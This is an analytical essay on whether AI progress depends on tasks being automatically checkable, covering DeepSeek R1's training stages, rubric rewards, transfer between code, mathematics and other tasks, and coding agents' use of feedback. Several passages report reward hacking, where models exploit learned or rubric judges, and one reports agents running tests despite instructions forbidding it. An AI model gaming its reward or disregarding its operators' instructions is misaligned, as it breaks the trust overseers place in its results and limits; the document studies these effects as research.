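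DeepSeek reports that on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved an average of 11.3 out of 15 problems and V3 solved 3.3. Memorized problems can't explain that gain, and they are unlikely to account for most of R1's progress in mathematics. DeepSeek also notes that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. That training data and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably both contributed.

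### Rewards for work without an answer key

Developers can also train on hard-to-check tasks by having a model judge the answers. DeepSeek published scores for several intermediate versions of R1, which show what this can achieve. One stage used reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. The final stage continued that training and added a reward for helpful answers. The table gives the gain from each stage in percentage points.

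| Test | Reasoning stage | Final stage with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +15.0 | +1.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | +6.0 | +1.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +5.7 | +25.5 |
| Arena-Hard | −3.8 | +16.7 |

By a difference-in-differences estimate, the two checkable tests gained on average about 10 points more than the two hard-to-check ones in the reasoning stage, and about 20 points less in the final stage. Which pair gained more depended on what the developers rewarded. The developers had already trained extensively on mathematics and coding by the final stage, which may be why those tests gained so little, so the result doesn't mean that hard-to-check work is easier to train. But it is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only helps where an exact check exists.

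To build the helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order, then trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The pairs used Arena-Hard's prompt format, and a language model also judged the final tests, so some of the gain may reflect skill at writing answers that model judges prefer. R1 also did well with human judges. In late January 2025 it shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. That ranking covers the finished model, so it doesn't show how much the last stage contributed.

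Rewarding a model in one domain did not guarantee improvement there. DeepSeek trained a safety judge on 106,000 labelled prompts and used it to provide a reward in R1's final training stage. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the company's safety test questions, compared with 17.6% for V3. The safety reward may have been too weak to offset the effects of the reasoning training.

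Learned judges also become less reliable as training continues, because the model finds answers that the judge overrates, a problem called reward hacking. In one DeepSeek run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell. The company concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a dependable reward is hard to build.

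Rubrics are an attempt to make the judge more reliable by replacing one overall opinion with a list of specific criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed them as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond verifiable domains. In medicine, many researchers use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with criteria written by experts. Each criterion has points, which are negative for undesirable content:

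*score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available*

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, 3 for asking when the pain began and −4 for suggesting exercise. An answer that does all three gets 4 of the 8 possible points, or 50%. A language model checks which criteria the answer meets, so the score can serve as a reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights on 4,000 of the questions, with a 32-billion-weight model as the grader, and kept 1,000 for testing.

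The expert still has to decide what a good answer contains, but only once per question instead of once per attempt, which makes checking cheap and fast. Reliability is harder, because a model can satisfy a list of criteria without giving a better answer overall. A higher rubric score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a higher score on a mathematics test, particularly if training used the same kind of rubric.

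Rubric design seems to matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied medical training with its own rubrics, in which 90.2% of criteria rewarded the presence of something and 8.6% rewarded its absence. The same patterns appeared, but were weaker, when it repeated the analysis with HealthBench, which is more balanced (76.1% presence and 22.5% absence). A rubric that mostly rewards inclusion encourages a model to add material and does little to discourage wrong or irrelevant content.

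Developers use rubric-based reinforcement learning for more than medicine. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites projects that use rubrics or similar rewards for creative writing, scientific research and emergency care.

### Progress on hard-to-score tasks

Models have continued to improve at tasks with no simple way to check the result. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models were getting better at METR's hard-to-score tasks as well as at coding and optimization. Models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review saw the central question as how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check.

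METR's results can't yet provide a difference-in-differences estimate because they don't measure gains in coding and hard-to-score work in a common unit. For coding, METR measures a time horizon, which doubles every few months. For hard-to-score work, its staff judged whether evaluations designed by models were useful, and none were. Hard-to-score work could be improving nearly as fast as coding or much more slowly.

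The improvement rules out the strongest version of the verifiability explanation, in which models can't make progress without an automatic check. It fits a weaker version, because companies may have created checks for research judgement using rubrics and model judges. Better pretraining or spillover from coding could also have produced it. METR evaluates finished models, so it can't tell which of these happened.

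I think R1's final stage is fairly good evidence that developers can make tasks verifiable to some extent. A learned judge can check answers quickly and cheaply, and the more reliable it is, the longer a model can train before it starts exploiting the judge's mistakes. This would explain why DeepSeek used preference rewards for hundreds of steps and automatic checks for thousands.

However, this argument could make the verifiability explanation impossible to refute, because whenever a model improved at a hard-to-check task, a supporter could say that somebody must have found a way to check it. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure a judge's reliability before training, for example by how often it agrees with independent experts. They could then train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, using judges of different reliability, and have other experts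 assess the results without knowing which judge was used. If verifiability matters, the copies trained with more reliable judges should improve more. If all the copies improve by about the same amount, the practice itself or the model's earlier training probably explains most of the improvement, as when Qwen improved after training with random rewards.

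## How training on code and mathematics spreads to other tasks

Training a model on one kind of task often changes how well it does others, which researchers call transfer. This is a problem for any comparison between domains. If training a model on code makes it better at legal analysis, its legal results are poor evidence about the features of legal work. The model would have improved even if legal work were hard to check, badly documented and commercially unimportant.

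In controlled experiments, training on code and mathematics has improved performance on some tasks, barely affected it on others and worsened it on a few. The outcome depends on the training method and probably on what the model learned in pretraining.

### The spillover equation

To allow for transfer, an equation for success on a task needs a term for every other task the model trained on:

*success on task i = starting level + (own effect × training on i) + (w₁ × training on task 1) + (w₂ × training on task 2) + …*

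Each *w* is a spillover weight, which measures how much a unit of training on another task changes success on task *i*. It is negative if the training lowers success.

Regressions on a task's own features omit the spillover terms. This biases the results if tasks that resemble code receive more spillover and also tend to have automatic checks. The regression would then attribute improvements from training on code to each task's own check, and would overestimate how much building a checker would help with a task unlike code. If every task received the same spillover, the constant would absorb it and the omission would be harmless.

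Transfer also biases difference-in-differences estimates, which subtract the gain in a comparison group from the gain in the treated group. Suppose training on code adds 30 percentage points to coding scores, and unrelated improvements add 5 points to both coding and legal analysis scores. The table shows the estimated effect of the training for different amounts of transfer.

| Transfer to legal analysis | Gain in coding | Gain in legal analysis | Estimate |
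|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| +12 points | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| +30 points | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| −10 points | 35 | −5 | 40 |

The estimate equals the true effect on coding minus the transfer. If transfer is complete, the estimate is zero, even though the training produced 30 of the 35 points in each domain.

### Changing the share of code in pretraining

In an early study of transfer, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared models trained only on text with one trained on text and code. The mixed model did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, note that the reported gains included legal reasoning. They also point out that the mixed model trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5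 billion, so the extra training could explain the difference.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, a relative gain of 3.4% over no code. It held up until 75% code and was 18.3% lower at 100%. Knowledge of the world got worse as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

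The order of training mattered too. A model that trained on code first and then mostly on text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on the same number of tokens of text alone.

When the total number of training tokens is fixed, adding code means removing text, so the measured effect is the transfer from code minus what the model would have learned from the removed text. Petty and colleagues separated the two by training models with 374 million weights in two ways. In one, code replaced text within a total of 132 billion tokens. In the other, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on up to 132 billion tokens of code.

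In both set-ups, code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into logical formulas, but it hurt performance on turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared root of several words, and general knowledge. The second set-up removed no text, so losing text can't be the only cause of the harm. Across a large collection of tasks, code increased the spread of scores and raised scores on the quarter of tasks that improved most, but the average change wasn't statistically significant.

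More recent work suggests that earlier studies may have credited code with the effects of the explanations around it. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from documents that mix code with explanation. They removed either the standalone programs or the mathematics, keeping the mixed documents when they removed the programs, and replaced what they removed with more of the remaining data. The table gives the relative change in score from including each kind of data.

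| Data included | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone code | Simple word problems (GSM8K) | +0.4% |
| Standalone code | Competition problems (MATH) | −22.6% |
| Standalone code | Olympiad problems | −47.2% |
| Standalone code | Everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −2.4% |
| Mathematics | Programming contests (CodeForces) | +37.1% |
| Mathematics | Predicting what code does (CruxEval) | −17.3% |
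| Mathematics | Everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −2.9% |

So mathematics helped with contest programming, but code did not help with hard mathematics. However, the model trained without code saw more mathematics. If code were a fifth of the corpus, replacing it with proportionally more of everything else would increase the amount of mathematics by a quarter. Code may therefore have taught the model something useful for mathematics, but less than the extra mathematics did.

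Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the mathematical text with more structured examples, which set out subgoals, derivation steps and checks, while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Scores rose by 23.2% on MATH and 47.8% on the olympiad problems, but fell by 6.3% on the simple word problems and by only about 1% on programming. This fits the idea that models learn to break problems into parts by reading worked examples that do so. But the structured examples were also over five times as long as ordinary ones from the MATH collection, so structure may not fully explain the results.

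Fine-tuning on code gives less clear results. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 14 base models with versions fine-tuned on code, ordinary language or an equal mix of the two. Code or the mix gave the best result on 64% of ordinary-language tasks. This is weak evidence of transfer, because two of the three fine-tuned versions included code, so one of them would do best about 67% of the time if all three were equally good. The figure was 86% for tasks that involved mathematics or understanding code, which is more convincing.

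Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and transfer can change with size. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models of two sizes on nine mixtures of data. Mixtures that improved one test often worsened similar tests in models with 240 million weights, but similar tests tended to improve together in models with 1 billion. Harm found in a small model may therefore disappear in a larger one.

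### Tasks that are easy to learn but don't transfer

Verifier's law describes how readily a model improves at the task it trains on, but transfer to other tasks depends on other factors. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) compared models that differed in only 30% of their pretraining data. Seeing more examples of a task detectably improved performance on 14 of 27 tasks, but the easiest task families to teach were not the ones that helped most with writing code.

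The best coding result came from filling three-quarters of the variable portion of the training data with data close to the target and one-quarter with easily learned artificial exercises. Using only the exercises gave a worse result than using none. An automatic scheduler that chose data based on the model's prediction errors soon cut the target-like data to under 5%, and it did worse than all three fixed mixtures built from the same sources.

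Spillover weights therefore depend on the other training data. The same exercises helped when combined with one kind of data and hurt without it, so the equation above is only an approximation for small changes in training.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. How much training transfers to other tasks varies sharply with the training domain, and a domain in which models improve quickly may be too narrow to help elsewhere. Easily checked puzzles could be one such domain.

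### Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more than models trained to imitate solutions. Since the models also differed in size, data and design, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by each method. The imitation training used solutions written by a larger model, while the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers.

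The table shows average scores over four tests in each group. "Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, programming and planning. "Non-reasoning" covers conversation, common sense, following instructions and detecting false statements.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

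These results show that transfer can badly distort a difference-in-differences estimate. With the non-reasoning tests as the comparison group, the estimated effect on mathematics is 26.1 − 7.5 = 18.6 points for reinforcement learning and 22.1 − (−24.6) = 46.7 points for imitation. Imitation raised mathematics scores less, and it looks two and a half times as effective only because it lowered scores on the non-reasoning tests.

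Reinforcement learning raised the planning test score from 10.7% to 65.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of its average gain in other reasoning. Imitation raised that score by a similar amount. The untrained model may have been failing the test mostly by answering in the wrong format, as in the multiple-choice tests that Lyu rescored. The gain in programming, from 29.7% to 40.6%, is better evidence of transfer because imitation lowered the programming score.

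Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. A second imitation-trained model learned from shorter solutions and improved only from 27.7 to 32.3 in mathematics, but its index for other reasoning was 741.5%. The index for the model trained by reinforcement learning was 79.6%.

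Reinforcement learning may do less damage than imitation because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues found that it shifted the probabilities of the model's words much less, and mainly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so". Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model.

### Which domains benefit from practice elsewhere

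*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains. Its dataset, Guru, has 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output or input) and answering questions about tables. Every problem has an automatic reward. A small language model compares science answers with a reference, and programs check answers in the other domains.

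The researchers took 3,000 problems from each of six domains and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on each set, plus copies on all 18,000 problems together. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on those domains directly. Training on all six domains generally matched or beat training on a single domain, though it used six times as many problems.

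Direct practice can greatly improve a model's score on a task. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Three other groups' models, which started from the same 7-billion-weight base and trained mostly on mathematics or science, scored at most 1% on new zebra puzzles. Cheng and colleagues' model, which had practised on such puzzles, scored 39.4%. All four had trained with automatic checks, so the difference must come from what they practised on and how much.

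Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on harder mathematics scored 21.7% on AIME, a school mathematics competition, compared with 15.8% for a model trained on a full range of problems. But it scored 73.1% on short Python problems, compared with 82.3% for the other model. Two companies that both train on mathematics could therefore see different effects on coding.

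### Transfer from work without an exact check

All six Guru domains have answers that can be checked, so those experiments can't show whether transfer depends on checking answers exactly. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by varying the training prompts and the reward separately. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, which were either competition mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with the answer key, or from a reward model, which scores the whole response by how much people would probably like it, without access to the key.

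| Practice and reward | MATH-500 | Short Python problems | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat requests raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics. Training on mathematics with an exact check kept a modest lead only on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7% on AIME). It also greatly improved answers to open-ended requests (the last two columns), but left them well below what chat training achieved. A model that another group trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still didn't close that gap, scoring 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

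A difference-in-differences estimate would be badly wrong here. The model that practised only on mathematics gained 8.2 points on MATH-500 and 25.6 on AlpacaEval, the comparison group, which gives an estimate of −17.4. Switching to log-odds doesn't correct the estimate, because the model gained more on AlpacaEval on that scale too (2.25 against 0.45).

These results weaken the case that reinforcement learning in mathematics depends on an exact check, at least for the first gains. The reward model may have learned to favor correct answers to some extent from the human preferences it was trained on. The training was also short, with only 60 rounds of updates. DeepSeek's model began to exploit its preference rewards in longer runs, so an exact check could still matter much more when training continues for longer.

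### Verifiability of one task, data for another

Cheng and colleagues suggest that practice on other tasks improves models' performance in mathematics, code and science because the base models saw so much of these subjects in pretraining. Almost any practice in reasoning then helps the models use what they already know. The earlier finding that random rewards can improve some Qwen models at mathematics is consistent with this explanation. Logic puzzles and tables are rarer in pretraining data, so a model has to learn more of the skills they require from direct practice.

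Their hypothesis amounts to this rough formula:

*transfer from task j to task i = training on j × relevance of j to i × what pretraining taught about i*

If this is right, performance on one task can depend on both the abundance of data for that task and the verifiability of another. Code is easy to check, so companies can train models on it heavily. Law has a huge literature, so a model may have a lot of legal knowledge for the training on code to bring out. A regression of legal performance on the features of legal work would attribute the improvement entirely to data, even though it also depended on the verifiability of code.

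The evidence for this hypothesis is only suggestive. Cheng and colleagues judged which domains were common in pretraining from general knowledge about such models, rather than by counting the data. Difficulty could also explain the results. Easier tests in mathematics and code improved readily with training on other domains, harder ones improved much less, and the tests with the lowest starting scores barely improved. Several of those lowest-scoring tests were in logic and simulation, so rarity and difficulty are correlated.

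Simulation does not fit well with a third explanation, that models improve in a domain when trained on similar material. Simulation problems consist of code, but training models to write code did little to improve their performance on them. To separate the effect of a domain's rarity in pretraining data from that of its difficulty, researchers could pretrain two copies of a model, adding text about logic puzzles to the data for only one, and then train both on mathematics alone. If rarity is the obstacle, the copy with the extra text should improve more on puzzles of the same difficulty.

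### A formal model of data spillovers

Economists have worked out what spillovers could mean for a whole economy. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, add them to the feedback loop described earlier, so that data from one task can raise AI's productivity in another. For a limited number of tasks, the amount of data that is useful for task *i* is:

*effective dataᵢ = Wᵢ₁ × data₁ + Wᵢ₂ × data₂ + …*

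*Wᵢⱼ* is the value for task *i* of a unit of data from task *j*, much like the spillover weights above. AI's productivity in the task is then:

*productivityᵢ = fᵢ × (effective dataᵢ)^η*

where *η* is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. The factor *fᵢ* covers differences between tasks in how well data turns into productivity. Farboodi and colleagues also interpret it as the speed at which a task accumulates data, and suggest that easily verified tasks accumulate it faster.

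For example, let *f* be 1 and *η* be 0.5. Suppose coding has 100 units of data and legal analysis has 4, and each unit of coding data counts as a quarter of a unit for legal analysis. Legal analysis then has 4 + 25 = 29 units of effective data and a productivity of √29 ≈ 5.4. Without the coding data, its productivity would be 2. Doubling the legal data raises productivity by only 7%, to √33 ≈ 5.7, while doubling the coding data raises it by 36%, to √54 ≈ 7.3.

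Without spillovers between tasks, automation in the model can stop partway if tasks are close substitutes, because AI keeps being used for the tasks it already does well and gathers most of its data from them. Farboodi and colleagues prove that AI eventually does almost every task if data from each task reaches every other with at least some minimum strength, directly or through a chain of other tasks.

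Automation can take a very long time to spread beyond a core of data-rich tasks. When the core's data mostly improves performance on the core itself and helps little elsewhere, the core is automated quickly while people keep doing most other work. The delay is longer when training on one core task helps the other core tasks a lot but helps tasks outside the core only a little. Coding and mathematics could be such a core.

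The model assumes these links instead of estimating them. Farboodi and colleagues describe how much transfer really occurs as an open empirical question. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who saw some transfer from coding to general reasoning but wanted "a lot more evidence". The model's weights also can't be negative, so it leaves out cases where training on one task harms another. In the experiments, training on code made models worse at some language tasks, and training them to imitate mathematics solutions ruined their ability to converse, so real spillovers could slow automation in some places.

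### Does transfer make verifiability matter less?

Transfer can weaken the correlation between a task's verifiability and AI's success at it. If training on code improves legal analysis, for example, models can become good at legal work that nobody can check automatically. Verifiability would then look less important, even though transfer can make it more important. The ability to check code would be improving performance on other tasks too.

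Both can be true because they concern different effects. In the example above, suppose a better checker doubles the useful data from the task it applies to. A better checker for legal analysis then raises legal productivity by 7%, while a better checker for code raises legal productivity by 36%. Legal performance therefore depends much more on the verifiability of code than on the verifiability of legal work. A regression across tasks estimates how each task's own verifiability affects performance on that task, and would miss most of the effect that code's verifiability has on other tasks.

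The evidence is less clear on how far the benefits of checkable training spread. Training on mathematics improved chat answers, but not nearly to the level that training on chat achieved, and it made almost no difference on zebra puzzles. Training on chat improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics improved chat, so these spillovers aren't unique to checkable tasks. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights. Spillovers could be stronger at leading companies, which train far larger models on far more kinds of task.

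If Cheng and colleagues are right about pretraining, training on code and mathematics should help more in hard-to-check fields that have a large literature. It would then improve legal analysis more than work in a young field such as designing AI evaluations, even if a program can't grade either.

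## Step-by-step feedback versus a final check in software

When people call code verifiable, they usually run together several properties of software work:

- **A final check.** A set of tests accepts or rejects the finished program, and a developer can use the verdict as a reward in training.
- **Messages during the work.** A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, points to the line it can't translate. A failing test shows which result was wrong, and a stack trace lists the function calls that led to a crash.
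- **Division into parts.** A programmer can write and test one function before starting on the next.

A task can have a final check without step-by-step feedback, or the reverse. A competition problem with an answer key has a final check, but the solver gets no comments on the intermediate steps. When a senior lawyer marks up a contract clause by clause, the drafter gets plenty of feedback, but no program can judge the finished document.

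Task ratings barely separate feedback density, decomposability and verification. The RL Feasibility Index gives the first two a single score, which correlates with verification at 0.92. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes a finer distinction, recording the result of running a program separately from the diagnostic evidence about it. Experiments can separate the properties further by changing one and holding the others constant.

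### The arithmetic of error recovery

Suppose a task has 50 linked steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. If it never repairs a mistake, it completes the task about 36% of the time (0.98^50). Now suppose that messages let it notice 80% of its errors, and that it repairs 90% of those. It then removes 72% of its errors, which cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.56%. Success rises to about 75.5% (0.9944^50). In general:

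*success = (1 − error rate × (1 − share noticed × share repaired))^(number of linked steps)*

Training against a final check should mainly lower the error rate. Error messages raise the share of errors that the model notices and repairs. Dividing the software into parts reduces the number of linked steps, because a fault in one part no longer breaks the others. But a model could also reach 75.5% without any error messages if training cut its error rate to 0.56% or if division left only 14 linked steps, so a high success rate isn't enough to identify which property produced it.

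A repair rate of 90% is realistic for some errors and too high for others. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) tested models on Java programs with deliberately introduced errors. The models repaired 94% of compiler errors when given the compiler's messages and 82% of logic errors when given test results. With only simple, generic feedback, they repaired 92% of compiler errors and 86% of logic errors, so telling them that something was wrong seems to have helped about as much as giving them the details.

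*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) looked at compilation errors that models had made themselves. After feedback, the program passed all its tests in only about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the type of error. Passing every test is a stricter standard than fixing the reported error, since the program may have other faults. If 10% of noticed errors were repaired, success on the 50-step task would rise only from 36% to 40%.

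### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of METR's results in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of skilled human work. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

*success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)*

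The half-life is the agent's time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks.

The model follows if a task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and each subtask fails independently with a probability that depends only on its length. It does not account for one unusually hard decision, or for an early mistake that makes later ones more likely.

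The model implies that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues put the ratio between a sixth and a quarter across AI models, so success falls more gradually with length than a single constant failure rate predicts. Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length could explain this, because an average of several such curves is flatter than any one of them.

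People's success rates also fall more slowly. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but adds that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

Ord also takes the model's fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. This inference is weak because, as with the regressions on task length, the fitted curve gives the overall failure rate but not the mixture of errors and repairs behind it. In the arithmetic above, an agent that repairs nothing has a half-life of 34 steps and one that repairs 72% of its errors has a half-life of 123 steps, yet their curves have exactly the same shape. Ord calls the results suggestive and leaves open whether they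 apply to other kinds of task.

### Agents that can't run code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, removed most of the messages and kept everything else. They gave three coding agents the same 200 SWE-bench bugs at five levels of permission to run code, for 3,000 attempts in all. At the strictest level, the instructions forbade running tests and project scripts, and the software the project needed was missing, but the agents could still read and edit every file.

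Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 63.5% of the bugs without running code and 65.5% with unlimited runs. Codex, running GPT-5.2, fixed 73.5% and 74%, respectively. The average difference of 1.25 percentage points was not statistically significant. Some agents ran a few tests despite instructions not to, so Lin and colleagues blocked the commands for running code for Claude Code on 100 of the bugs. It fixed 63 of these, compared with 67 when it could use the commands freely.

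Running code changed the outcome in 37 of the 400 pairs of attempts by these two agents, 21 times for the better and 16 times for the worse. These results are compatible with a real benefit of about 4 points, but not with a large one.

The effect was small partly because the agents usually had little to correct. In 54% to 66% of cases, they made a single edit and never revised it. It was also small because the agents' own tests missed the errors that mattered. Lin and colleagues examined bugs that an agent failed to fix either way but had tested after editing. The agent's tests had passed at least once in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex, yet the fixes failed the official tests. In the formula, the share of errors noticed was low, so a good repair rate could not have helped much.

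The models may also not have needed messages because their training had already covered these projects well. The bugs come from popular public Python software such as Django. Lin and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model whose training data predates SWE-bench Verified, also showed no difference (10% either way). This only partly answers the concern, because SWE-bench Verified is a selection from an older benchmark, and the fixes were public before the selection was released.

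Results are very different for a language with little public code. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues (2026) tested models on 180 tasks in ABAP, the language companies use to customize SAP's business software. GPT-5 solved 19.3% on its first attempt and had solved 77.1% after up to five rounds of compiler messages and test results.

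Wallraven and colleagues had no comparison group that simply tried again. This is a serious gap, because six independent attempts with a 19.3% chance each would succeed 72% of the time. But extra attempts probably don't explain the whole improvement. By the end, GPT-5 solved most tasks either in all ten repetitions or in at most one. Retries alone could raise a task's success rate above 90% only if each attempt had at least a 33% chance. If about three-quarters of the tasks had reached that rate through retries alone, GPT-5's first-attempt score would have been about 25% or higher.

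Most of GPT-5's failed attempts in ABAP had syntax errors, which a compiler always detects. *PROBE* (2026) found that feedback mainly reduced compilation errors, while crashes and wrong outputs changed less. This fits GPT-5.4's jump from 0% to 100% in Whitespace once it could test its programs. Feedback seems to help most where a model doesn't know the language well, so it partly substitutes for training data. It helps less when the model has misunderstood what the program should do.

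### Rewards for steps and for results

An agent that needs few messages while it works may still benefit from more detailed feedback in training. If it takes 100 actions and receives only an outcome reward, which scores the final result, ordinary reinforcement learning gives all 100 the same credit, including the useless ones in a successful attempt and the good ones in a failed attempt. A process reward instead scores individual steps.

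Early work on process rewards, in 2022 and 2023, focused on mathematics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, with showing that supervising individual steps can improve reasoning. However, the judge of a mathematical step is usually another trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such a judge can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided this problem in R1 by rewarding finished answers instead of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's presumed approach.

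Software offers a way around this, because a program can test unfinished work. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the official tests on a copy of the project after every edit. If a bug had four failing tests and an edit made one of them pass, that edit earned credit for a quarter of the repair. An edit that broke something lost credit, so the agent could not gain credit by breaking code and then fixing it. They also gave a little credit for opening the files that the real fix had changed. They used the test results only in the training signal, so the agent received no extra messages as it worked.

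Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, assigned credit to individual steps using only the final check. They chose up to four decisions in an attempt, restored the project to its state just before each one, and had the model take a different action and continue to the end. They credited the original decision if the original attempt passed the final tests and the alternative failed, and gave it no credit if both had the same result.

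The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified. The two studies used different models, so only the differences within a row are comparable.

| Study | Before training | Final check only | With credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 53.6% | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| Li and colleagues | about 23% | 36.4% | 41.7% |

Credit for steps added 4 to 5 points in both studies. The final check alone produced more than half of the total gain in the first study and about 70% in the second. Replaying decisions takes a lot of computing, but when Li and colleagues gave ordinary training the same amount of time, it reached only 36.7%. In a smaller experiment, the advantage of replaying disappeared when they made restoring and replaying the project take four times as much computing.

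Cui and colleagues also found that removing only the test-based credit lowered performance by 3.1 points, and removing only the credit for opening the right files lowered it by 1.8. Trained models can help as judges too. In Li and colleagues' study, a model that scored steps against a rubric brought the success rate to 39.1%, between the results for the final check alone and for replay.

### Training on software without running it

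*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to fix bugs without compiling or running any code. (This is Yuxiang Wei, not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.) The model wrote fixes for bug reports from public projects, and a short program compared the text of each fix with the one programmers had actually adopted. The program gave a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format.

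The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model with under 100 billion weights. That result still depended on running code after training, because the system wrote 500 candidate fixes per bug and used tests to help choose one.

A simpler comparison gave each model the files that needed changing and allowed it a single attempt, with no tests to guide it:

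| Model | Correct format | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained to imitate solutions | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% must come from Llama learning to produce edits in the valid format. Among bugs for which it produced a valid edit, Llama fixed 44% before training and 36% afterwards. These shares aren't a fair test of skill, because before training Llama may have managed the format mainly on easier bugs. The 5.2-point lead over the model trained by imitation is more informative because both models had mastered the format.

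*SWE-RL* is good evidence that training can work without executing code, but it still used a final check. Every attempt received an automatic score based on a known solution. The score was fast and took little compute, but it was not very reliable, because a correct fix written differently from that solution scored badly.

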